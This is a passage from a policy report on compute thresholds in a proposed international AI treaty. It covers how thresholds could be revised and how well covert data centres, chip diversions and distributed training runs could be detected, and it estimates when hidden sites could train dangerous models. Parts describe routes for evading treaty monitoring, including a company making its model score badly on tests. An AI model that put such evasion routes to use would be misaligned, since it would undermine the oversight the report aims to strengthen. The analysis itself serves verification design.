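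An agreement would make E harder to measure, since nobody could lawfully train the large models that studies of E compare. Researchers could run controlled experiments below the threshold, but gains in small runs may not match gains in large ones. The United States and China would probably each produce their own estimate, and their dispute over the threshold would become a dispute over which estimate is right. The country that wanted a higher threshold could hold back its best methods to keep its estimate low.

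Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, discuss a different formula, which would set the threshold ten times below the largest known training run. It is easier to calculate, but it tracks the size of runs and could miss efficiency improvements. They also warn that leading companies might disclose information selectively to influence the result.

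Under a benchmark trigger, if a reference model took C₁ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new model reached it with C₂, the panel would multiply the threshold by C₂ ÷ C₁. The newer of the two Alibaba models compared earlier did better with about an eleventh of the compute, so this rule would have lowered a threshold of 10^24 FLOP to about 9 × 10^22 in 7.5 months.

This method responds to real models and captures gains from data and reasoning training. But the trigger comes only after someone has trained the more efficient model and disclosed its compute, and a violator could already be using the same methods. The size of the cut also depends a lot on the reference model. A panel that compared GPT-5 with the apparently wasteful Grok 4 would have cut the threshold fivefold after a month, which is far too much. Companies and governments can also manipulate the trigger. A company that wants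 a higher threshold could make its model perform badly on the tests, and a rival or government that wants a lower one could tune a small model to score well.

An expert panel with discretion over the threshold can weigh all this evidence together and react to a sudden breakthrough such as the transformer, but how fast it acts depends on its rules. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler advise revising thresholds as often as "every couple of months", whereas Miotti and Wasil's conference meets once a year. Erben and colleagues expect companies to time their projects around predictable reviews and to disclose information selectively to a standing body. Discretion is also the method most exposed to vetoes, because every change needs a new decision.

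| Method | Delay | Main route for manipulation | Effect of a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor | None after signing | Bargaining over the factor before signing | Threshold keeps falling |
| Measured efficiency | Probably a year or more | Withholding methods or data | Dispute over the measurement |
| Benchmark trigger | Until someone trains, tests and discloses a more efficient model | Poor or inflated test scores | Dispute over the tests |
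| Panel | Days to a year, depending on the rules | Selective disclosure and political pressure | Threshold stays where it is |

A combination of these approaches looks better than any one alone. The threshold could fall by a modest fixed factor each year unless both the United States and China voted to slow the decline, and the Director-General could cut it further after a breakthrough, subject to the 30-day rule. A veto would then stop only the extra cuts. None of the drafts described here contains this arrangement. Governments may be reluctant to sign an agreement that tightens automatically when they disagree, but one that loosens automatically has the same defect.

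### Laws that let thresholds move either way

Existing laws also provide for changes to their thresholds, but they do not presume that the figure should fall. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, considering developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which does not need a vote in Parliament. Parliament or the Council of member states can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. An uncontested change therefore takes at least three months to take effect after the Commission adopts it, unless both bodies say sooner that they will not object.

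In the United States, the revoked executive order left updates to the Secretary of Commerce. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set an initial threshold of 10^26 FLOP and would have let a state agency revise it. SB 53, the California law that followed, keeps 10^26 and requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027. The legislature would have to enact any change. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, treats some mechanism for updates as essential to any compute threshold.

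The most specific advice on the European threshold came from Erben and colleagues, who recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They thought 10^25 would soon cover too many models for regulators to assess, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

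By Erben and colleagues' reasoning, the threshold should keep rising. The compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold reviewed every six months would have to anticipate a doubling. They would lower it to account for better algorithms only as a "last resort" when other tools fail. One such tool is the Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

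An American export rule went further by letting the threshold rise automatically. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models with published weights and closed models less powerful than the best of these, since restricting exports of models weaker than those anyone could download would achieve little. Each time a developer published a more powerful model, the control would have covered fewer closed ones. The department withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

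Linking the limit to published models makes sense for exports but would be dangerous in a treaty. Anyone who published a powerful model would raise the limit for everyone else just when governments had most reason to worry.

### Why regulators and treaty drafters pull in different directions

Regulators use a threshold to decide which models to examine first. A threshold that is too low gives them too many models to assess and burdens small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips and better algorithms bring less wealthy developers over a fixed threshold each year, which makes oversight more expensive even if nobody changes the rule. They also mention reasons for raising a threshold that are unrelated to compute, such as evidence that the models covered pose little risk. A model that the threshold misses is still subject to other laws, and regulators can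 usually act after its release. Heim also co-wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, so the two works are not independent support for this view.

Treaty drafters want to stop anyone from training a dangerous model at all, because they assume that one failure could be irreversible and that no later test would catch it. They therefore care about a model's absolute ability. In their view, a model that could help someone build superintelligence remains dangerous even after ten better ones exist, though a regulator focused on the most advanced systems could ignore it by then.

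The two aims soon lead to very different thresholds. Suppose a regulator and a treaty body both start at 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator raises its threshold 4.5-fold a year to match the growth of the largest runs, it reaches about 9 × 10^26 after three years. If the treaty body lowers its threshold to match a threefold yearly fall in required compute, it reaches about 4 × 10^23, more than 2,000 times lower. A government that joined such a treaty would therefore need a separate threshold for its domestic rules, and could not adopt the treaty's threshold by amending the AI Act or a similar law.

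Regulators' case for raising their thresholds has weakened since 2025 because it assumed that the most advanced models would keep using more compute. By Anthropic's account, most of its recent Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, so the threshold Erben and colleagues recommended would not have covered them. Erben and colleagues had already written that if efficiency gains outpaced the growth in training runs, regulators might have to lower the threshold and exempt models developed before a certain date, so that the rule did not apply to hundreds of older models.

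## What monitoring has been shown to find, by size of site

Lowering a threshold helps only while the sites able to exceed it are large enough to detect. A few researchers have tried to estimate the smallest detectable site. They usually put it at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 10 megawatts (MW) of power, but the evidence for that figure is thin.

In the fullest account, Koopmanschap and Barten took eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and sorted the measures by purpose: watching sites that governments have declared, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. For each purpose, they looked for a threshold below which the measures stop working, and they found a clear one only for undeclared sites. All eight proposals include ways to watch declared sites, but the plans by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre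 include no way to find undeclared ones.

### Declared sites and new chips

A lower threshold raises the cost of monitoring by adding sites, but it does not make any one chip at a declared site harder to watch, because inspectors already know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a strict regime, taken largely from the MIRI draft, in which every chip sits in a monitored building. Inspectors have physical access, cameras watch the hardware, instruments measure power and network traffic, and a verifier reruns some of the declared work. If doubts remain, the operator can cut the power and inspectors can confirm that the chips are off.

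That last resort is the main reason Koopmanschap and Barten consider this task solvable. The tools that would let permitted work continue are less mature. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where cloud companies cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who wants to fool them. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, governments might have to choose between weaker assurance and switching off valuable hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse the political difficulty of switching it off.

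New chips are easy to count because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site or, as a last resort, halt production. Barnett also considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold.

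A falling threshold still makes chip tracking harder, because smaller diversions start to matter. The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so a site with 10,000 needs 0.05% of them and a site with 1,000 needs 0.005%. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that small diversions are easier, but they see no particular size at which tracking would fail. Secret chip factories might become feasible at very low thresholds, but such a factory would be larger and easier to find than the computing sites it supplied, so the search for sites would fail before the search for factories.

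If tracking works, inspectors need to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach unmonitored sites afterwards. But Barnett warns that governments expecting an agreement might stockpile chips beforehand.

### Why small sites are hard to find

Data centres can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Computing equipment turns the electricity it uses into heat, so a 10 MW site must remove about 10 MW of heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the group builds its public database of AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

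A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents covers only about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment normally serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A group of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building therefore looks odd from above. Koopmanschap and Barten trace how this oddity fades:

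| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Same kind of equipment on US commercial buildings | Data centres worldwide above that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square metres | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of all buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
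| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of all buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts in the last column come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, who covered only labelled data centres and probably missed some large ones.

The evidence for a loss of visibility is strongest at the bottom of the table, where a site fits inside a 12-metre container and has the same cooling as a shop. It is weaker at 1,000 H100-equivalents. Central chillers are about as rare on commercial buildings overall as cooling towers are on smaller commercial buildings, so the rarity of the equipment cannot explain a sharp drop in visibility between 10 MW and 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a judgement that a chiller beside a small or mid-size building attracts no attention, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too.

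Electricity records have the same weakness. Computing sites draw steady power day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also produce one. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. At 0.1 MW, a computing site resembles any of the millions of American businesses that run refrigeration or work around the clock. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other loads as AI training. Combining images and power records narrows the list of candidates more than using either alone.

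Satellites can monitor a site without anyone's permission, but aircraft need access to airspace and power monitoring needs the cooperation of utilities. Vibration and noise sensors have to be close to the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but cannot search a whole country for sites. Monitoring a rival's territory therefore depends mostly on what satellites can see.

Satellites detect cooling, so the detection limit is an amount of heat, and the computing speed it corresponds to can change. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* gives power and speed for several of the largest sites. At those ratios, 10 MW of computing equipment supplies about 8,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents, so the usual conversion is reasonable for current hardware. As chips do more work per watt, a 10 MW site will hold more computing power, and the detection limit in H100-equivalents would rise even if satellite monitoring stayed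 equally good.

### The satellite classifier

The 10 MW figure is based largely on one experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer released a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

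Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total number of sites in the sample, so it is hard to know how much confidence to place in the perfect score. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a program able to recognise half of all small sites would still miss all four about once in 16 tries. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW (roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents), so reliability could start to drop anywhere in that range.

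They also do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a scan of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads, and someone would have to check each one.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single open-source analysis. They think it is enough to show that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected, but it does not establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that do not appear in public research.

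Other evidence suggests that size alone does not guarantee detection. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although a single one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. All these findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

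### Counting chips

Investigators can also start from the number of chips manufacturers have sold and work out where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and placed 15% in identified sites.

These are probably H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

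The 15% figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. The same sites would hold about 12% of a total of 20.2 million. By September 2026, Epoch AI covered 86 sites with 44% of global AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. On 3 December the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

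Coverage roughly tripled in about a year, largely because Epoch AI added more sites. The original 15% therefore reflected how much of the world one small research group had examined, and was a poor measure of what monitoring could find. For the same reason, not all of the remaining 54% is hidden. Epoch AI generally studies the largest sites first, mostly excludes those that opened before 2024, and covers the United States more fully than other countries. It says that many data centres below 100 MW are missing, and Clymer's program began to fail at a tenth of that size.

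Finding sites for the database is also easier than finding them under a treaty would be, because Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or someone else's database, and then confirms it with images and permits. The method does work to some extent in China. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI site by computing speed. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, well above the supposed detection limit.

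Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as one group. For the other 3.36 million, Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists a mix of owners: smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own hardware, and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

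The bound is very loose. A million H100-equivalents is about the size of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has 824 MW of computing equipment, and another site like it would be hard to overlook. But the same chips could instead fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each. Chip accounting is therefore more useful for bounding the total amount of undeclared hardware than the size of any one site.

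Even the total is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for the chips Google designs for itself runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and that 1.4 million spread is larger than the million chips supposedly left over. The 1.12 million credited to Chinese companies also excludes smuggled hardware. One estimate put smuggling into China at more than 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips in 2024. Governments could narrow these ranges by demanding sales records that Epoch AI cannot see. They would still have to find the chips, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's ownership data do not show the country.

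Even so, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips more than searching for secret data centres. They argue that covert buildings may be difficult to detect, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They suggest that inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure none leave. Later chips could report their own location, if engineers can protect them from tampering. Scher and Thiergart would still look for covert buildings, but they expect the chip count to be more reliable.

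### What other verification studies say about scale

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues give the same figure as Koopmanschap and Barten. They think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that sites above 100,000 are hard to hide. They expect governments could locate the large ones within days or weeks. This agreement may be weak evidence, because Koopmanschap and Barten drew heavily on the MIRI draft, and Scher and colleagues describe no test of their own.

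For smaller sites, Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to search alongside the treaty's inspectors. Police, tax offices and utilities can probably find much smaller sites than a satellite can, so the detection limit may be well below 10,000 in a country whose government wants to find violators, but it would be higher where the government is the violator. Barnett points out that countries would have to prove to their rivals that they have no significant untracked hardware, including at military sites they may not want foreigners to enter. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. No single detection limit fits every country, and the higher limit is the safer basis for a treaty between rivals.

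*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, offers a longer list of ways to find undeclared clusters but gives no minimum size for the clusters they could detect. The list includes inspections, satellite and infrared images, news and social media, and records from companies that supply data centres. Suppliers' records could be valuable because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest adapting the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking the designs of nuclear facilities. Inspectors would check that a declared data centre has no hidden rooms that could hold another cluster.

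Harack and colleagues, in a 2025 study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also do not specify the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten classify most of the study's methods as the same as those of Baker and colleagues, including satellites, aircraft, whistleblowers and human intelligence. However, Harack and colleagues include power monitoring, while Baker and colleagues include cyber and signals intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten see limits to both, because a steady power load does not prove that a site is doing AI work and the most distinctive network traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

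The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls compute "detectable" when discussing large-scale development, and it gives no minimum size. The Board reasons that large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. That is true, but it doesn't show that a site of 1,000 chips could be detected. The Board's experts disagreed more about declared hardware. Their estimates for building verification into chips, to a standard that rival states would trust, ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. If the pessimists are right, monitoring declared sites would depend much more on resident inspectors and on switching hardware off.

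The studies therefore disagree more about which task needs the most work than about how large a site must be to be detected, which most of them don't specify. Koopmanschap and Barten think the success of verification will depend on finding undeclared sites, but they advise against concentrating research on this task because the other two have unsolved problems where progress may be easier.

### Training spread over several sites

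A detection limit for single sites assumes that a prohibited training run happens in one place. In distributed training, several sites divide the work and exchange results over a network, so each can be smaller than a site that does the whole run. Scher and Thiergart gave the example of a large run split among groups of about 5,000 chips. Each group would draw about 5 MW, which is in the range that Clymer's sample left untested. Scher and Thiergart concluded that inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

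Splitting training across distant sites makes it less efficient, because connections between sites are much slower than those inside a data centre. How much this matters at the scale of a frontier model was still uncertain in 2026. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody had attempted. Barnett thinks the danger depends on further advances, but that these would be difficult to reverse, and he wants an agreement to restrict research on the subject.

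MIRI added the memory part of its draft's cluster limit in April 2026 because of results from the simulator. It judged that limits on speed and network bandwidth alone made the ban on linked clusters too hard to enforce, so the draft now also requires any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to register. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. These figures depend on the extrapolation, and MIRI published them in a short summary ahead of the full research report.

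Barnett lists two responses besides a lower cluster limit. Internet providers could look for unusual patterns of data transfer, though a competent violator might avoid notice, and intelligence agencies could investigate suspected networks directly.

MIRI thinks a network of small installations large enough to train a frontier model would be highly unlikely to stay secret, largely because so many people would be involved. It would need tens of thousands of installations, and technicians would have to visit each one. Any of them could report the network, and the draft would protect and reward those who did. Challenge inspections might also find evidence at one site that leads to the others. Once most existing chips are registered, a violator would also struggle to gather enough unregistered ones.

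That conclusion is persuasive for a frontier-scale run with today's methods, but it weakens as algorithms improve. If a dangerous model needed a tenth of the compute, the network could have roughly a tenth as many installations, with fewer technicians to report it and fewer missing chips for auditors to notice. The memory limit would still keep each installation small, so a violator would need more of them, but each would be far too small for satellites to pick out. Detection would then depend mostly on chip records and informants, and no one has published a measurement of the smallest network they can reveal.

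## Calculations of when a falling threshold passes the limit of detection

How soon a forbidden training run could fit inside a hidden site depends on the site's size, the compute the model needs and the speed of algorithmic progress. Published evidence gives at least a rough range for each. The dates below are this report's own calculations from those ranges.

### The time left

Let F be the most computation that an unobserved site can supply:

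F = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. Let T be the compute a dangerous model needs today and r the catch-up rate, the factor by which that requirement falls each year. After t years the model needs T ÷ r^t, and the site becomes big enough when this equals F:

T ÷ r^t = F

r^t = T ÷ F

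t = ln(T ÷ F) ÷ ln r

If T is a hundred times F and r is 10, the hidden site will be big enough in two years. If T is already below F, it is big enough now.

The time left is inversely proportional to ln r, so raising r 20-fold, from 3 to 60, shortens it only 3.7-fold. Doubling F shortens the time left by ln 2 ÷ ln r years, however much was left. That is 7.6 months at r = 3 and two months at r = 60.

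### A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents

The first case uses the detection limit that the satellite evidence supports, however thinly. Over 90 days at full rated speed, a site of that size supplies:

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose T is 10^27 FLOP, the level at which *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan would ban training. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider replying to backslashN, guessed that the next frontier model would take a similar amount, about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the large run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Today the hidden site would need more than three years to perform 10^27 FLOP.

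| Catch-up rate r | Time left at full use | Time left at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 20 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 60 | 7 to 8 months | 10 months |

Keeping thousands of chips busy is hard, and at 40% utilisation the site supplies only 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That adds ten months at r = 3 but less than three months at r = 60.

Full use is less extreme than it sounds, however, because an H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, which gives the same number of operations as full use at 16 bits, and their draft counts 8-bit operations in full. By Nesov's figures, Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

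The table shows when a 90-day run could begin, so the finished model would appear three months later. A violator could also start sooner and run for longer. If it uses the same methods throughout the run, it finishes earliest with a run of 1 ÷ ln r years. If it planned a longer run, it would finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms and running for less time. The best length is 11 months at r = 3, five months at r = 10 and three months at r = 60. At r = 3, the 11-month run would finish about 2.1 years from now, six months ahead of a 90-day run, but investigators would have nearly a year to notice the site.

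### Sixteen chips, then one

The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. In a year at full speed, such a cluster supplies:

16 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

This is half the draft's Strict Threshold. If a dangerous model needs exactly 10^24 FLOP, the time left is 7.6 months at r = 3 and two months at r = 60. MIRI is betting that T is higher than 10^24 FLOP, so this case describes a treaty that set its threshold correctly but left no margin.

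Barnett gives no date for his end point, a single consumer graphics card able to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card with a tenth of an H100's speed, roughly what the fastest gaming cards offered in 2025, performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in a year.

| Catch-up rate r | 16 H100-equivalents, T = 10^24 | One card, T = 10^24 | One card, T = 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 5.3 years | 11.5 years |
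| 10 | 3.6 months | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 20 | 2.8 months | 1.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 1.4 years | 3.1 years |

The times for a single card are probably too short. A gaming card has less memory than an H100, which slows the training of large models, and few people would run one at full load for a year.

Scher and colleagues make a parallel argument about the smallest cluster that governments must monitor. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, that cluster size must shrink at the same rate to give the same assurance. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, the limit would reach one H100 after two and a half years and one gaming card after 4.6 years. If the compute needed fell twentyfold a year (r = 20), the limit would reach the gaming card in 1.7 years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary people's computers, and they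 think it would be wrong even if it worked. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict research as well as compute.

By the formula, cutting the cluster limit from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents would add 7.6 months at r = 3, or two months at r = 60, before the threshold passes the limit of detection. Each further halving would add the same time and be harder to enforce than the last.

### What delay costs

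Between revisions, a threshold becomes too high by a factor of r raised to the number of years that have passed.

| Delay | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 120 days | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| One year | 3 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Two years | 9 | 100 | 400 | 3,600 |

A month's delay hardly matters at any of these rates, because T is uncertain by more than a factor of 1.4. The MIRI draft's 30-day emergency orders are therefore fast enough, if the Executive Council confirms them. Yearly reviews are too slow at all but the lowest rate. At r = 10, a threshold that was right at one review is ten times too high by the next.

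Drafters could compensate by setting each year's threshold at the level they expect to need at the end of the year. The rule would then be too strict by a factor of r in the first weeks and about right in the last. Setting the threshold at the geometric mean of the year's starting and ending levels would make it too strict by a factor of √r at the start and too lenient by the same factor at the end. That factor is about 1.7 at r = 3 and nearly 8 at r = 60. More frequent reviews reduce the error without this trade-off, but each review is another chance for a veto.

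The longest delay is the one to two years that MIRI expects before its draft takes effect, followed by the 120 days for registering clusters. In the first case, with T at 10^27 and the site at full use, a two-year wait leaves about four months at r = 3 and nothing at r = 10 or above. A one-year wait leaves about six weeks at r = 10. In the second case, at every rate, the time runs out before the agreement begins. A treaty could avoid some of this loss by counting the threshold's decline from the day negotiators agree on the figure, so that slow ratification would not freeze the threshold. That would not help with hidden sites, which would become more capable in the meantime.

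### How far the assumptions hold

Nobody knows T, and a tenfold error in T matters as much as most of the disagreement over r. Each factor of ten in T adds or removes 2.1 years at r = 3, one year at r = 10 and seven months at r = 60. If T is 10^28, the site with 10,000 H100-equivalents becomes big enough after 4.4 years at r = 3 and 1.2 years at r = 60.

The latest disclosures suggest a lower T. By Kaplan's account, most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, an amount the hidden site could perform in 117 days at full use. If the danger starts at 10^26 FLOP, algorithmic gains would bring it within reach of a 90-day run at the site after three months at r = 3 and after about three weeks at r = 60.

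One person who replied to backslashN applied this reasoning to Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* to delay superintelligence until 2040. The commenter thought that covert projects would be easier than *AI 2040* had modelled, so the pause could not last as long. Nesov replied to backslashN that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's figures don't settle this, because they describe models that the company judged safe enough to release.

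The value of r is also uncertain, partly because it may depend on the size of the run. In the controlled experiments, the rate was about 1.6 for small runs. At that rate, the threshold would pass the limit of detection after 5.5 years in the first case and about 18 months in the second.

The size of the run matters little in the first case, where the required compute has to fall only 13-fold, from 10^27 to 7.7 × 10^25, because methods that help at one end of that range should mostly help at the other. It matters much more for the single graphics card, where the required compute has to fall more than 300,000-fold from 10^27. Gains that developers measured on very large runs may not carry over to runs that small, so single-card dates based on large-run rates could be several years too early.

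For a capability beyond any existing model, the time left in the first case is 1.1 to 1.6 years at the lower half of the 5- to 20-fold range. Using the 80% interval of 2 to 200 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, it is 3.7 years at the low end and about six months at the high end.

The formula also assumes that F stays fixed, although better hardware raises it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the same compute will fit into smaller facilities and eventually onto consumer chips. A site just below 10 MW can therefore do more each year. If chips do g times as much work per watt each year, the time left becomes ln(T ÷ F) ÷ ln(r × g). At an illustrative g of 1.4, the time left in the first case falls from 2.3 to 1.8 years at r = 3, and by less than a month at r = 60. This hardware effect applies mainly before the agreement begins or if chip tracking fails, because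 inspectors under a working agreement would follow new chips from the factory.

Past trends may not last either. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden improvements, which give little warning, while a steady threefold fall would give plenty. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7. Another improvement of that size would shorten the first case at r = 3 from 2.3 years to about six months. They also think that methods outside deep learning would probably use far less compute, and that their agreement would fail if one of these methods succeeded.

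AI systems could also speed up ordinary progress. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more algorithms research, even if training runs do not grow much.

The same formula gives the rate that a long pause would require. For the hidden site to remain too small until 2040, about 13 years from now, r would have to be no higher than 1.2 if T is 10^27:

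r = 13^(1/13) ≈ 1.2

The 13 in the base is T ÷ F, which happens to match the number of years. A rate of 1.2 is well below even the 1.6 that the small-scale experiments found, so a 13-year pause would need much slower algorithmic progress, much better detection or a much higher T.

### What a lower threshold costs

Lower thresholds bring more people under the rules. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. At r = 3, the cluster limit would fall to one H100 in two and a half years. One H100 costs about $31,000 at that price, which a small company or a university department could afford.

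Limits on total compute have the same problem. After one year at r = 3, the Monitored Threshold would be 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which a fast gaming card could perform in about 13 months. After two years, the card would need a little over four months. At r = 20, the threshold after one year would be low enough for the card to reach in two months.

The draft would place heavy obligations on anyone above these levels. A developer must hand over all its training code before a monitored run and give the treaty's staff supervised access to all its training data, which might include medical or banking records. Inspectors can refuse the run if the access is insufficient. Owners of clusters above the limit must submit a register of every chip, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chip. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners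 of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues do not think remote use is especially burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. That seems reasonable for an ordinary business, but less so for a hospital or laboratory that keeps its computers on site to protect its data.

Large companies can bear such costs more easily. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects Anthropic's recommended threshold of 10^25 FLOP to affect his company more than most developers. He believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold may cover more of its models. But that threshold imposes reporting duties on a few wealthy firms, whereas the MIRI draft requires prior approval from foreign inspectors at a level a thousand times lower.

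False alarms increase as the threshold falls. If one team needed a week to check each labelled data centre, checking those above 10 MW would take up to 25 team-years, and checking those above 0.1 MW would take 190 to 580, on the counts Koopmanschap and Barten use. Checking ordinary businesses with similar power use would add to that. Inspectors would have to enter some military bases or private premises, and a rival might suspect them of using the search as cover for spying. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, but accept that these may limit enforcement before the technology does.

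Scher and colleagues concede that governments could use the monitoring of chips and researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. That reply is stronger for monitoring a few hundred large data centres than for monitoring small businesses, because each cut to the threshold makes monitoring more intrusive while the danger it guards against stays the same.

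### Can an unverifiable limit still deter?

A threshold below the limit of detection can still be useful. Most companies and universities would obey it even if inspectors rarely checked, because their staff could report them and they have a lot to lose. The enforcement problem is then limited to people willing to break the law in secret. MIRI relies partly on this reasoning in keeping a cluster limit that it doubts inspectors can reliably monitor.

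The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives a more general form of the argument, about monitoring AI hardware between rival states. It draws on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell on adversaries who will cheat only if they expect to escape notice. Such a party stays honest when:

p × C > G

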